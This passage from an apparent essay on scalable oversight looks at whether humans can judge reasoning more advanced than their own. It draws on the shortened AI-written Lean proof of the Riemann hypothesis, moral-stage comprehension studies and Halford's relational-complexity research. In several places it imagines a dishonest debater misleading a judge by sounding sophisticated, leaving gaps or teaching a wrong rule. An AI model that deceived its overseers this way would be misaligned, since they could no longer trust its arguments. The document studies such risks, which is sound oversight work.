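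### Shortening the proof

Volunteers immediately tried to find out what the 17 million lines contained. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of the files had any comments. The final argument made up 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including established mathematical theories that nobody had put into Lean before. When the volunteers automatically removed everything the theorem didn't depend on, the code shrank by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

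On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two far shorter versions, again with Claude.

| Version | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,374,215 | 175,187 |
| Readable, 25 November | about 300,000 | 801 |
| Compact, 25 November | about 76,000 | 792 |

Sernau outlined the method. Many definitions in the original refer to other definitions, so repetitions in different files can go unnoticed. He wrote everything out in full to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then reorganized the result into definitions. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Building the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary computer with Mathlib already installed can build the new version in one or two hours. On 26 November the mathematician Michael Rubinstein announced that he had finished checking the compact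 version and that the tools had found no errors.

Superinteressante had written that shortening a proof requires understanding it. That was probably true of Radziwiłł's half page, but Sernau's versions suggest that a proof can be shortened without any person understanding it. Claude wrote all the new code and documentation, while the researchers gave direction and advice, and no mathematician had read the result from beginning to end. This was safe because Claude and the researchers could use the kernel after every change to check whether the proof still held.

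It is hard to say how long a version for human readers would be. Mathematicians call the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one the *de Bruijn factor* (Computational Complexity, a theoretical computer science blog, 2026). Nobody can calculate it here without a human proof. ITHome estimates that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages, but it bases this on the ratio of Alpöge's code to his 250,000 pages, which he had already called a joke.

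Rubinstein has come closest to a readable account with a guide to the ideas behind the proof, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages, and a central step still rests on 13 assumptions that the guide doesn't prove.

### New ideas, or only great length?

In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated. The quasi-Riemann proof made such a connection. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had expected it to, and quotes Dunn's description of "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

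This looks most like the second of the three things stage theorists mean by "new", a new organisation of parts that people already have. The specialists knew all the parts, which may be why they could work through the proof in weeks. But they had failed to put the parts together themselves, so the episode also fits Commons's claim that lower-order actions lack coordination. Still, it would be a stretch to say that the model reasoned at a higher stage than Dunn or Radziwiłł, because they understood the combination once they saw it.

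The full proof is harder to judge. In the first days, Tao's impression was that it uses the full power of modern work in two advanced areas of number theory, and another mathematician, Filippo Nuccio, commented that it seems to contain practically all the number theory of the last fifty years. The joint statement mentions "the new ideas in this proof" without describing them.

The length of the code is poor evidence either way. Most of the original was groundwork that Lean's library lacked. Even the 6.6% used for the final argument came to over a million lines, about 15 times as many as the whole compact version. In interviews covered by HeadTopics and held before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Daniel Litt distinguished between proofs that people can't understand because nobody has explained them well and proofs too complicated to read in a lifetime. The 76,000-line compact version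 makes the first more likely here.

Poor explanation can still be a serious obstacle. Superinteressante reports that in August the number theorist Youness Lamzouri tried to read a paper by Claude on a related problem and gave up after two hours. He thought there was something in it, but found it too complicated and "not human". Mathematicians who write up their own proofs know which steps matter and which are technicalities, and remember the approaches that failed. Tao calls this knowledge a "penumbra" and says that a machine's proof can be entirely correct and lack it. Another mathematician, Bryce Kerr, no longer reads such papers directly. He asks an AI system for the new ideas and the overall plan, then tries to fill in the details himself. This is a sensible way to learn because working out the details would expose a bad explanation, a check that a judge who only read the explanation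 would not have.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objections

Some computer scientists deny that an unread formal proof counts as mathematical knowledge. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have defended a version of this view since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that people come to believe a theorem because others read its proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) restates their conclusion that formal proofs of program correctness are long, mechanical and unreadable, so nobody puts them through the process that produces belief.

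In their 2026 paper, DeMillo and Lipton apply the argument to OpenAI's release, which they call industrial pollution. Proofs now take almost no effort to produce, but human attention is as limited as before. They object to machine-checked proofs on three grounds they call specification, regress and utility.

DeMillo and Lipton use *specification* to mean the definitions. Leonhard Euler believed he had proved that in every solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame built from four bars gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians took another century to find a definition that excluded such cases. DeMillo and Lipton warn that an AI system may misread a conjecture when it writes the definitions, and then correctly prove the wrong statement.

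A proof assistant would have caught Euler's mistake, because no sound kernel accepts a proof that the formula holds for a definition of "solid" that includes picture frames. But it would have accepted a proof that defined "solid" too narrowly, for example as "cube". A better program can't remove this problem altogether. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* describes a "grounding regress" in which checking by machine that a formal statement matches an informal question requires someone to formalize the question first. Someone must then check that version against the question too, so eventually a person has to judge what a formula means.

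*Asking the Right Question* (2026) accepts that people must make this judgement but points out that it is a much smaller task than reading the proof. The reader has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and can ignore the rest. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) adds that people can test specifications as well as read them, for example by *fuzzing*, which means trying large numbers of automatically generated inputs. DeMillo and Lipton's objection hardly affects the Riemann proof, because experts had agreed on the statement in advance. It is much more serious for a theorem whose statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions that an AI system wrote and nobody has read.

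*Regress* is the problem of who checks the checker. DeMillo and Lipton say a mathematician has to trust the model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. That list is too long, because with a kernel nobody has to trust the model, and its translation matters only where it affects the statement. They also say that the second kernel, nanoda, failed to reject the false Collatz disproof because of shared blind spots, but that kernel had a different bug. They are right that some trust is still needed, and they cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert faults that nobody would find by reading a program's source code.

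DeMillo and Lipton's most serious worry about regress is that a single false lemma in a core shared library could corrupt every proof that uses it, since anything follows from a contradiction. The more proofs AI systems add, the harder such a lemma would be to notice. One answer is that a corrected kernel can recheck a whole library from the axioms up, which nobody can do with a century of journals. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure for truly interesting theorems, but the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture were already counterexamples. Their paper doesn't mention Alpöge's proof.

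The objection from *utility* would hold even if every definition were right and every kernel perfect. DeMillo and Lipton say that a verified proof nobody can read carries a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They think a proof is valuable because other people can reuse its techniques elsewhere. Tao has warned that undigested machine solutions may discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. DeMillo and Lipton go further, saying that an unreadable proof doesn't function as a proof at all. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg seems to agree. He told the interviewers that, for him, 20 billion tokens of Lean that nobody could read wouldn't be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

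A single reliable bit may be very useful to someone supervising an AI system, because it tells her whether she can depend on a claim. The mathematician Ken Ono points out that hundreds or even thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. DeMillo and Lipton reply that these results are valid whether or not the hypothesis is true. Strictly speaking, they are right, but anyone who wants to use a conclusion from one of these papers needs to know that the hypothesis is true.

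A kernel's verdict on one proof doesn't help the judge assess the next claim. In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman recalls describing a problem to a famous mathematician, who quickly identified conditions that Friedman and his advisor had taken months to find. Friedman attributes this to mental pictures that the mathematician had spent many years forming and correcting. A judge who has received a thousand correct verdicts from a kernel may have formed no such pictures, and will depend on it just as much for the next one.

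Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told interviewers that a checked proof would be a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could divide it up and study one part at a time. The physicist Adam Brown expects AI systems to become better than people at explaining proofs too. So far, experts have extracted the idea of the quasi-Riemann proof within weeks, but half a century of work on the four-colour theorem has produced only a shorter proof and a formal one, with no satisfying explanation. Dividing a proof into parts may therefore not be enough to explain it.

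If a company believes its AI system has proved something important, DeMillo and Lipton propose that it submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to explain it, defend its definitions and answer questions. Alpöge would probably struggle with some of the questions, since he says he hasn't mastered parts of the proof. This is a good test of whether anyone understands a result, but not of whether the result is true. A fluent speaker could also convince listeners who didn't know the field that a false theorem was true.

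The reception of the Riemann proof was a social process, but the people involved scrutinised the theorem and the tools instead of the argument. Within a day, dozens had compiled the code, and others had compared statements and run their own kernels. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof but, according to Business Standard, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

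### Questions without exact statements

Mathematics shows that a judge can have good grounds to accept a piece of reasoning before she understands it. But the Riemann proof had advantages that few other questions offer. Specialists agreed on the statement before the proof existed, every step had to obey fixed rules, and a computer could check all the steps without help from an opponent.

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system whether to close a rural hospital, and receives a 4,000-page analysis that recommends closure. As with the fairness of the grant policy, people could disagree about any formal definition of "the hospital should close". In the Riemann case, experts had to judge once, at the start, what the formal statement meant. Readers of the hospital analysis would have to make such judgments throughout the argument, whenever a step depends on what counts as a comparable patient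 or an acceptable journey to the next hospital.

Shortening the hospital analysis would also be less safe than shortening the proof. When Claude cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines, a kernel could confirm that the shorter version proved the same theorem. If an AI system cut the hospital analysis to ten pages, the minister could read all of it, but no program could confirm that it had kept the considerations that mattered. The summary might leave out an assumption she would have rejected, for example that ambulances can use the mountain road in winter.

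## Experiments on understanding reasoning above one's own stage

The minister who reads the ten-page summary has no kernel to check it for her, so her ability to judge it depends largely on whether she can understand reasoning more advanced than her own. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s. Their best-known experiments use moral arguments, because Kohlberg's scheme lets researchers assign a stage both to a person and to a sentence she reads.

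Kohlberg's interviewers asked people whether Heinz should steal a drug that he can't afford and that might save his dying wife. A person's stage depends on her reasons, not on her answer. At stage 1 people consider only what authorities permit and punish. Most children at this stage oppose the theft, but Crain gives the example of one who thinks Heinz may steal the drug because "he asked first and it's not like he stole something big", so nobody will punish him. At stage 2 people consider what each person stands to gain, at stage 3 what a good husband or friend would do, and at stage 4 what keeps society in order. At stage 5 they ask which rights and agreements a fair society needs. Kohlberg also described a stage 6, based on universal principles of justice, but interviewers hardly ever find it.

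### Preferring a statement and restating it

Researchers can easily measure which statements people prefer by asking for ratings or rankings. To measure understanding, they ask people to restate a statement in their own words, and count the paraphrase as accurate only if it is at the same stage of reasoning as the original.

Suppose the statement is "Heinz shouldn't steal, because laws protect people only if everyone can count on others to keep them." One person restates it as "If we all made exceptions, nobody could rely on the law," which keeps the stage 4 reason. Another says, "He shouldn't steal because the police will catch him." He remembers the conclusion and that the reason involved the law, but he has replaced the stage 4 reason with a stage 1 reason. The researchers would have missed this if they had only asked whether he agreed with the statement.

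In 1969 James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg studied how people respond to moral arguments from different stages. Nisan and Koriat (1989) cite the study as evidence that people rate higher-stage arguments more favourably. They consider the possibility that people compare justifications by an internal standard, and that this standard is Kohlberg's ordering of the stages.

Rest continued this work in *The Hierarchical Nature of Moral Judgment* (1973), which examined both comprehension and preference. In one part of the study, he asked 47 people to rank statements from the six stages. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden report in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (2001) that this ranking gave no clear positive result, which they attribute to the small sample.

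Lawrence Walker, Brian de Vries and Shelley Bichard criticised the early studies for leaving out some stages and for not ruling out the difficulty of the language as an explanation. In their own 1984 study, participants compared pairs of statements drawn from five stages. The researchers measured each participant's own stage with Kohlberg's interview and used criteria from his scoring manual to determine the highest stage she could understand. They could then separate the comparisons she understood well enough from those she didn't. Participants again valued the higher-stage statements more.

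In several such experiments, people preferred reasoning above their own stage and rejected reasoning below it, but they could accurately paraphrase statements only up to one stage above their own. Someone at stage 3 might choose a stage 5 statement as the best but be unable to say what it means.

Boom and colleagues find it puzzling that people can restate reasoning even one stage above their own. If stage 4 really is a new structured whole, someone at stage 3 shouldn't be able to restate its reasoning. Interviews may underestimate people by making them come up with reasons themselves. They may also record how someone usually reasons rather than the best she can do. In either case, a judge could follow somewhat more than her own arguments suggest.

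A stage 6 argument would not reach a stage 3 judge intact through a chain of people who each explain it to someone one stage lower. A paraphrase that stays at stage 6 would soon reach someone who couldn't restate it. If one of the explanations lowers the stage, the judge receives a different argument from the one she was supposed to assess.

### Ranking nine reasons from simplistic to wise

Boom and colleagues tested whether people could rank moral reasons without having to explain them. They based their predictions on Piaget's idea of *reflective abstraction*, in which people advance by reflecting on their own way of thinking. Someone at stage 3 judges actions by what the people around her expect. She may then notice that everybody else does the same within their own circle, and see why society needs something more. After this, she should recognise stage 3 arguments as inadequate, even when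 she agrees with their conclusions. She has not been through the stages above her new one, so she should rank arguments from those stages inconsistently.

The participants were 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school students. They ranked nine statements taken from Kohlberg's scoring manual, one for each of stages 1 to 5 and one for each of the four intermediate stages. They did this three times, with reasons for not stealing the drug, reasons about a promise, and reasons for stealing the drug to save a life. All nine statements in a set supported the same action and were of roughly equal length. Participants sorted them from "simplistic" to "wise", whether or not they agreed with the action. (The instructions avoided the word "moral" because the Dutch equivalent makes students think of old-fashioned rules.)

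Boom and colleagues calculated the correlation between each person's ranking and Kohlberg's order, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. All but one group also took a multiple-choice test of moral reasoning, which covers stages 1 to 4.

| Group | People | Average age | Average test score, as a stage | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order | Clear order up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
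| Russian grade 8 | 103 | 14.0 | 2.85 | .34 | stage 3 |
| Russian grade 10 | 93 | 16.0 | 2.99 | .42 | stage 3 |
| Dutch students, 1999 | 278 | 20.7 | not tested | .53 | stage 4 |
| Dutch students, 1998 | 275 | 23.4 | 3.26 | .59 | stage 4 |

Someone guessing would put five in ten pairs of statements in Kohlberg's order. A correlation of .59 corresponds roughly to getting about seven in ten pairs right, and .34 to about six in ten.

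The last column of the table comes from a method that finds the spacing between statements that best fits a group's rankings. Boom and colleagues illustrate it with 50 imaginary people who rank four statements. Forty-seven put the stage 1 statement first, but only 24 put stage 3 third and 28 put stage 4 fourth. The best-fitting positions are −1.66 for stage 1 and 0.44, 0.56 and 0.66 for the other three, so stage 1 is far from the others, which are close together. The correlation in this example is .92, mostly because stage 1 is easy to pick out. A judge could likewise do very well on easy comparisons but little better than chance on hard ones.

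In the real data, the university students clearly separated the full stages up to stage 4, and the school students did so up to stage 3. Above those stages, the statements levelled off in perceived wisdom. The school students could tell that stage 4 and stage 5 reasons were wiser than stage 1 reasons, but as a group they could not tell whether stage 4 or stage 5 reasons were wiser. Boom and colleagues also divided participants by test score instead of school. The average correlation rose from .33 in the lowest of three groups to .48 in the middle one and about .62 in the highest, and the higher-scoring groups kept the statements in order further up the scale.

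The university students' rankings stayed orderly for stages somewhat above their own average score of 3.26. This would fit the earlier finding that people can understand reasoning about one stage above their own, but the multiple-choice test had no items above stage 4 and may have scored the students too low.

Individual participants ranked the statements very inconsistently, and only 2 of the 749 gave the same order for all three sets. The statement between stages 4 and 5 ranked lower than expected, at a point where Kohlberg had once placed a temporary phase of moral relativism. Among the youngest students, one stage 3 statement was badly out of line with the rest. It was the only statement that appealed to authority and important people, and Boom and colleagues suspect that its wording influenced the students more than its reasoning did.

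### Why a judge's preference is a weak signal

The rankings in the earlier experiments suggest that people can tell better reasoning from childish reasoning even when they don't understand the better reasoning. A judge at stage 3 can therefore probably tell a stage 5 argument from a childish one. This ability is less useful if both debaters reason well above her stage, because neither will offer a childish argument. She then has to choose between two arguments of the kind for which participants' rankings were scattered.

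A larger panel of judges wouldn't necessarily help. Averaging removes random mistakes, which is why the 275 students in the 1998 group produced a clear order up to stage 4 even though their individual rankings were so uneven. But their average positions for stages 4 and 5 did not differ significantly, and adding more judges won't reliably give the right order if they have no tendency towards it.

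A debater who knows all this has an incentive to sound advanced. "Heinz must honour the dignity that every social contract presupposes" has the vocabulary of stage 5 but gives hardly any reason for or against stealing. Rest anticipated a similar problem in the Defining Issues Test, the questionnaire that Hofmann and colleagues later used. It includes a few lofty-sounding but meaningless items, and researchers discard the answers of people who rate too many of them as important. Researchers can do this because they already know which items are meaningless, whereas a debate judge has nobody to tell her which arguments are.

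*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) describes two experiments that show how hard it is to know whether a feeling of preference reflects a real difference between the options. In one, people could pick out which of two problems had a solution without knowing the solution. In the other, people saw drawings of irregular polygons too briefly to recognise them later, but still liked them better than new ones and couldn't explain why. People in the first experiment had noticed a real difference, while those in the second were responding only to having seen the polygons before. A debater could get the same effect by repeating a phrase.

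According to Rest and colleagues, scores on the Defining Issues Test have correlations in the .60s with measures of moral comprehension, so people who choose the more advanced considerations generally understand more. A correlation of .65 means that each measure accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other. This would help someone select judges from a large group, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a particular judge is right to prefer a particular argument, especially one that an opponent wrote to persuade her.

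### Difficult words and political sympathies

Higher-stage statements tend to contain more abstract words and longer sentences, so participants might have preferred them for their sophisticated English or Dutch, and might have failed to paraphrase them because the sentences were hard. Walker and his colleagues controlled for language difficulty in 1984 and still found that participants preferred higher stages. Boom and colleagues scored the complexity of the sentences in their study and found no significant correlation with stage.

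These controls make it unlikely that language explains the whole pattern, but they don't show that people are immune to impressive language. In both studies the researchers tried to keep difficulty from giving the higher stages an advantage, whereas a debater can make a weak argument as elaborate as she likes.

Verbal ability may also affect scores on tests of moral reasoning. Boom and colleagues mention a correlation of .49 between verbal intelligence and a written test, but the correlation is at most .30 for interviews. Kohlberg assumed that people need a certain level of intelligence to reach a given moral stage, so scores should correlate somewhat with intelligence even if his stages are real.

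Nicholas Emler and his colleagues argue that stages 4 and 5 differ in politics rather than development, with conservatives attracted to law and order and liberals to rights. Boom and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule this out for the higher stages. Political differences could help explain why the ranks given to higher-stage statements had more than one peak, which would happen if some participants consistently ranked them high and others lower.

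Scores on the Defining Issues Test correlate between .40 and .65 with political attitudes. Together with measures of cultural ideology, they predict up to two-thirds of the variation in opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech. Rest and colleagues reply that correlated things can still be different, like height and weight, and that the test's scores predict other outcomes even after controlling for politics. They may well be right about the test, but the correlation is a problem for a judge whatever its cause, since she may find an argument wiser because it comes from her political side.

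### Rest's schemas

Some critics fault Kohlberg's model itself. Dennis Krebs, who spent years researching the model, concludes in *An Evolutionary Reconceptualization of Kohlberg’s Model of Moral Development* (2005) that it is poorly equipped to explain the moral judgments people make in everyday life. Others have called it biased towards men, Western culture or one school of philosophy.

Rest kept much of Kohlberg's theory but gave up its strict stages. Thoma (2023), one of his collaborators, dates this change to the 1970s, when Rest began to question whether people really move up one stage at a time. Rest and colleagues describe development as a gradual shift in how often people use different *schemas*, general patterns of knowledge in long-term memory that people use to interpret new information. They distinguish three:

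- *Personal interests* covers Kohlberg's stages 2 and 3. People justify an action by what it means for those involved and for the people they care about.
- *Maintaining norms* comes from stage 4. People think that society needs rules that apply to everyone, and that it is enough to show that a rule requires something.
- *Postconventional* thinking corresponds to stages 5 and 6. People judge the rules themselves by ideals that everyone affected could share and debate.

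Kohlberg trusted what people could explain, and teased users of the Defining Issues Test that it reminded him of alchemy. Rest and colleagues reply that people often can't describe how they reach their judgments, and that even experts frequently can't explain how they solve problems in their own field. They add that it is easier to pick your telephone number of ten years ago from a list than to recall it. If they are right, some participants who couldn't restate a statement may have understood it well enough to judge it.

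But the schema account also gives a reason to distrust judgments of short statements. The items on the Defining Issues Test are deliberately incomplete. Each gives just enough of a line of reasoning to activate a schema, and the reader fills in the rest from memory. If an item makes no sense to her or seems simplistic, she rates it low. If she rates it highly, she may be approving an argument that she supplied herself. A step in a debate is also incomplete, so a dishonest debater could leave a gap and let the judge fill it with a better reason than he has.

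How settled a person is in one schema also matters. Rest and colleagues used more than 40,000 completed questionnaires to separate people with one dominant schema from people who relied on all three more equally. They report that a dominant schema makes moral problems easier to process. Their measures include how often someone can't decide what a character should do and how much her answers vary between dilemmas. A judge moving from one schema to the next may therefore be less consistent than someone settled in the simpler one. The settled judge is not necessarily more accurate, because someone who firmly believes in maintaining norms will consistently undervalue a good argument against a law.

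### Single statements and whole arguments

None of these experiments tested whether people can check higher-stage reasoning step by step, as debate and amplification require. Participants saw finished statements, usually a sentence long. Nobody divided a stage 5 argument into steps, showed the steps to people at stage 3, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The paraphrase studies show that a typical stage 3 reader can't restate a stage 5 reason as a whole, but she might still be able to check parts of it.

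A lower-stage judge might check every step of the reasoning and still miss its overall point. *Moral Text Comprehension* (Narvaez, 2001) reviews studies in which younger children failed to understand the moral theme a story was meant to convey. A theme belongs to the story as a whole, so a child who could explain each event might still not find it.

The experiments also had no independent right answer. Researchers counted a ranking as correct if it matched Kohlberg's manual, and philosophers dispute whether his higher stages are morally better. Even if they are, a high-stage argument can rest on a false premise. Suppose a debater claims that Heinz should take the drug because a right to life outweighs a right to property, but the drug doesn't work. A judge who recognises the reasoning as stage 5 and ranks it first will still be wrong about what Heinz should do. She needs somebody to tell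 her that the drug doesn't work, which she could understand at any stage.

The participants had no opponent who could raise such an objection, and they couldn't ask what a statement meant. A debate would allow both. Hints and other support often help people do things they can't do alone. If a judge mistook a stage 5 reason about rights for a warning about the police, an honest debater could see the mistake in her paraphrase and correct it before she gave her verdict.

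## Experiments on splitting tasks to fit a limited mind

Unlike a moral dilemma, a balance-beam problem has a right answer that anyone can see by letting go of the beam. The rule for finding that answer also divides into small steps. The *torque* of a weight is the weight multiplied by its distance from the pivot, and the side with more torque goes down. If the left side has 2 weights at distance 5 and the right side has 3 weights at distance 4, the torques are 2 × 5 = 10 and 3 × 4 = 12, so the right side goes down. Psychologists call this a *conflict problem* because one side has more weight and the other has its weights farther from the pivot.

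### Siegler's four rules

In 1976 Robert Siegler tested 120 children aged about 5 to 17 on 30 problems, 18 of them conflict problems. *Learning to Understand the Balance Beam* (Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well, 1986) reports that he matched 107 of the children to one of four rules.

| Rule | Method | Answer to 2 at distance 5 against 3 at distance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Compare the weights only | Right side down |
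| II | Compare the weights, and look at distance only if the weights are equal | Right side down |
| III | Consider both, but guess when they conflict | A guess |
| IV | Multiply weight by distance on each side and compare | Right side down |

A five-year-old who only counts weights gets this problem right, while a teenager who knows that distance also matters may guess wrong. If the 3 weights were at distance 3, their torque would be only 9, and Rules I and II would both give the wrong answer. So a single correct answer is weak evidence of how someone reached it.

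Of the 30 youngest children, 23 used Rule I. Rule III was the most common among the older children, and only 5 of the 30 oldest used Rule IV. Adults do little better. Across several experiments, about 20% followed the multiplication rule. Hardiman and colleagues object that Rule III groups together many strategies, some of them far from guessing. Researchers also disagree about whether children progress by adopting rules at all. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland present a neural network that shifts from Rule I to Rule II, and they don't treat the shift as a break between stages.

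The rule that so few people discover is easy to use. Siegler taught it to three ten-year-olds, who then applied it successfully. A child told to multiply, multiply again and compare needs only arithmetic they have already mastered. Three children are very few, though, and their success doesn't show whether they knew why one multiplies. (When the beam tilts slightly, a weight at distance 4 moves four times as far as a weight at distance 1, so it counts four times as much.)

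Someone who understands the balance beam can also use the rule to find a missing weight or distance, for example that 3 weights must be at distance 4 to balance 2 weights at distance 6. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, say they wouldn't credit a child with understanding if the child could only predict which side goes down.

Adults, too, can know a rule without knowing when it applies. Nearly all university students can calculate an average by adding the scores and dividing by how many there are. But Hardiman and colleagues report that few adults can combine the averages of two groups of different sizes. If 10 people average 60 points and 30 people average 80, the overall average is 75, but someone who ignores the group sizes will say 70. Students who practised on the balance beam later did better on such problems, perhaps because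 they could picture the larger group pulling the balance point towards itself.

A dishonest teacher could also give the child a different rule, to add weight and distance. In the first problem, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 both equal 7, so the child would wrongly conclude that the beam balances, despite doing every sum correctly. Testing the rule on 1 weight at distance 3 against 3 weights at distance 1 wouldn't expose the error, because that beam does balance and adding also gives the right answer there. The child would have to try another arrangement, or have an honest opponent suggest one.

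### What help is worth

In Commons's model, help lowers the order of complexity at which a person has to work to solve a problem. Without help, she has to work at the order of the problem. She can work one order lower if she can imitate a demonstration or follow written directions, two orders lower if somebody tells her each step, and three orders lower if somebody moves her through the steps, as a parent guides a child's hand. In the model, finding a problem is also one order harder than solving it once someone has stated it.

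On this scale, Siegler's ten-year-olds solved conflict problems using skills up to two orders below those they would have needed to work out the rule alone. The figures are part of the model, so they don't establish that a particular explanation raises a particular person's performance by a whole order. But they show why performance with step-by-step instructions is poor evidence of a person's own stage.

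The psychologist Kurt Fischer distinguished a person's *functional level*, the best they do on their own, from their *optimal level*, the best they do in a familiar area with strong support, such as a demonstration just beforehand. In his studies, children who had just heard a complicated story about people being nice and mean to each other could tell one of similar complexity. When they had to make up a story without the model, they went back to simpler ones within minutes. Restoring the support raised their performance again. Fischer thought people could relate several abstract ideas in one system from about age 18 to 20 with good support, but that many managed it alone only years later, if ever.

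Support of this kind therefore raises performance quickly, but the gain doesn't last unless the person goes on to practise. That may not matter for a judge, who only needs to follow the explanation long enough to reach a sound verdict. The greater difficulty is that in a debate her support comes from the debaters, and one of them may be teaching her a wrong rule, such as adding when she should multiply.

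### How many things a person can relate at once

Graeme Halford and his colleagues measure difficulty by *relational complexity*, the number of variables a person has to relate at once. They count only the hardest step, and assume that the person uses the least demanding strategy available to people. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps but has low complexity, because each step involves only the next pea and the running total. A short question can be much harder, such as "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" (The answer is Wednesday.) This question is hard because its parts mean little until the reader relates them to each other.

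People can make a task less complex by *segmentation*, which means splitting it into steps and doing them one after another, or by *chunking*, which means treating several variables as one. A driver uses chunking when reading speed, which relates distance to time, as a single number on a dial. The balance beam problem has four variables, a weight and a distance on each side. If someone splits it into steps, each multiplication relates only three numbers (the weight, the distance and the torque), and the final comparison relates only the two torques.

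An experiment with young children shows how much splitting a task can help. The children learned the order of coloured blocks from pairs such as "red above green" and "green above blue". In one version they built the tower, so they could put green on blue and then red on green. In the other they had to say beforehand whether red or blue would be higher, which meant combining both pairs in their heads. Building was easier. But when Glenda Andrews and Halford varied how many pairs a single decision required, that number explained most of the difference in difficulty, and whether children built or predicted then mattered little. In an earlier study, children under five nearly always succeeded when they could use one relation at a time and rarely succeeded when they had to combine two.

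Adults have a similar difficulty at a higher level. In the sentence "The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed," readers have to work out who liked whom, who watched whom and who laughed at more or less the same time. When Andrews and Halford asked people to rate such sentences, 88% of the sentences rated incomprehensible had five roles to fill, and nearly all of those were nested like this one. "The actor liked the teacher that watched the clown that laughed" has the same five roles but is easy, because readers can assign them in order.

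Sentences might be a special case, so Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested the limit with graphs in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). The graphs showed *interactions*, in which the effect of one factor depends on others. If a fertiliser helps tomatoes more than beans, the interaction is two-way. If that difference is larger in wet summers than in dry ones, the interaction is three-way, and if this also depends on the soil, it is four-way. Participants couldn't easily split the problem up, because they would miss the pattern if they looked at one factor at a time.

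The participants were academics used to interpreting such data, according to the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005). They were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Halford and his colleagues concluded that people can handle about four variables. In 1998 Halford had also counted the outcome, here the size of the crop, which would make the limit five. The limit of four roughly agrees with an earlier survey of 30 academics and graduate students, who named the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. It also fits memory research in *The Magical Mystery Four*, which puts the central memory store of young adults at three to five meaningful items.

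If these studies are right, experts have better chunks than other people but don't relate many more variables at once. A physicist can think about force as mass times acceleration because she long ago condensed acceleration into one idea, and speed before that. This is encouraging for splitting tasks, since an expert's reasoning should then consist of steps small enough for other adults. But Halford and colleagues also say that people form chunks by learning over time, so an adult judge may lack the chunks that make the steps small.

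A chunk hides the relations inside it, even from people who have learned it. A driver who reads her speed off a dial has to unpack it into distance and time to work out what would happen if the distance doubled and the time halved. The health minister's ten-page summary can hide assumptions in the same way.

People who can neither split a task nor chunk it may simplify it without noticing. University of Queensland (2005) describes Halford's concern that overloaded workers will leave out part of a task and so make the wrong decision. In his 2005 experiment, participants' confidence fell along with their performance, so people get some warning. A procedure could therefore let judges say that a step is too large instead of forcing a verdict.

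A weakness of Halford's theory is that it could explain away almost any result. If someone copes with seven variables, a defender can always say that the person must have chunked some of them. Halford and colleagues accept that researchers must first establish how people do a task, and they cite predictions made in advance. One prediction, which a later experiment confirmed, was that children of two and three could judge a balance beam by weight alone or by distance alone. Siegler had found neither rule before about the age of five.

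The levels in this theory match Piaget's stages fairly well. Children can typically relate three variables at about age five and four variables at about eleven, and Halford and colleagues link these abilities to concrete and formal operations. But Halford and colleagues don't think development jumps from stage to stage. More capacity lets a child acquire new concepts, though this still takes experience, and a child with less capacity can often do the same task if someone divides it suitably. On this view, a higher-stage argument is "new" only because it is too large to hold in mind. This is the weakest of the three meanings of "new" discussed earlier and the most favourable to debate and amplification.

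### Three cards and an even total

Dividing a task into small pieces isn't enough if nothing passes between them. Suppose three cards each show a 0 or a 1, and Alice claims that the total is even. There are eight possible arrangements:

| Total | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| Even | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| Odd | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

Three judges each see a different pair of cards and answer yes or no to Alice's claim. Whatever a judge sees, the hidden card could make the total either even or odd. For example, if a judge sees 0 and 1, a hidden 1 makes the total even and a hidden 0 makes it odd. If the judges must never reject a true claim, each has to say yes to every pair, so they will accept every false claim too.

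Counting votes wouldn't help either. Each judge sees each of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 once over the four even arrangements and once over the four odd ones. So however the judges decide to vote, the even arrangements get the same total number of yes votes as the odd ones, which means true claims can't all get more votes than false ones.

One judge can look at the first two cards and write a note saying whether their total is odd or even. A second judge then sees only the note and the third card. If the cards are 1, 0 and 1, the first judge writes "odd". The third card is also odd, and two odd numbers make an even total, so Alice is right. Each judge has still looked at only two things, and with 100 cards the same method takes 99 steps.

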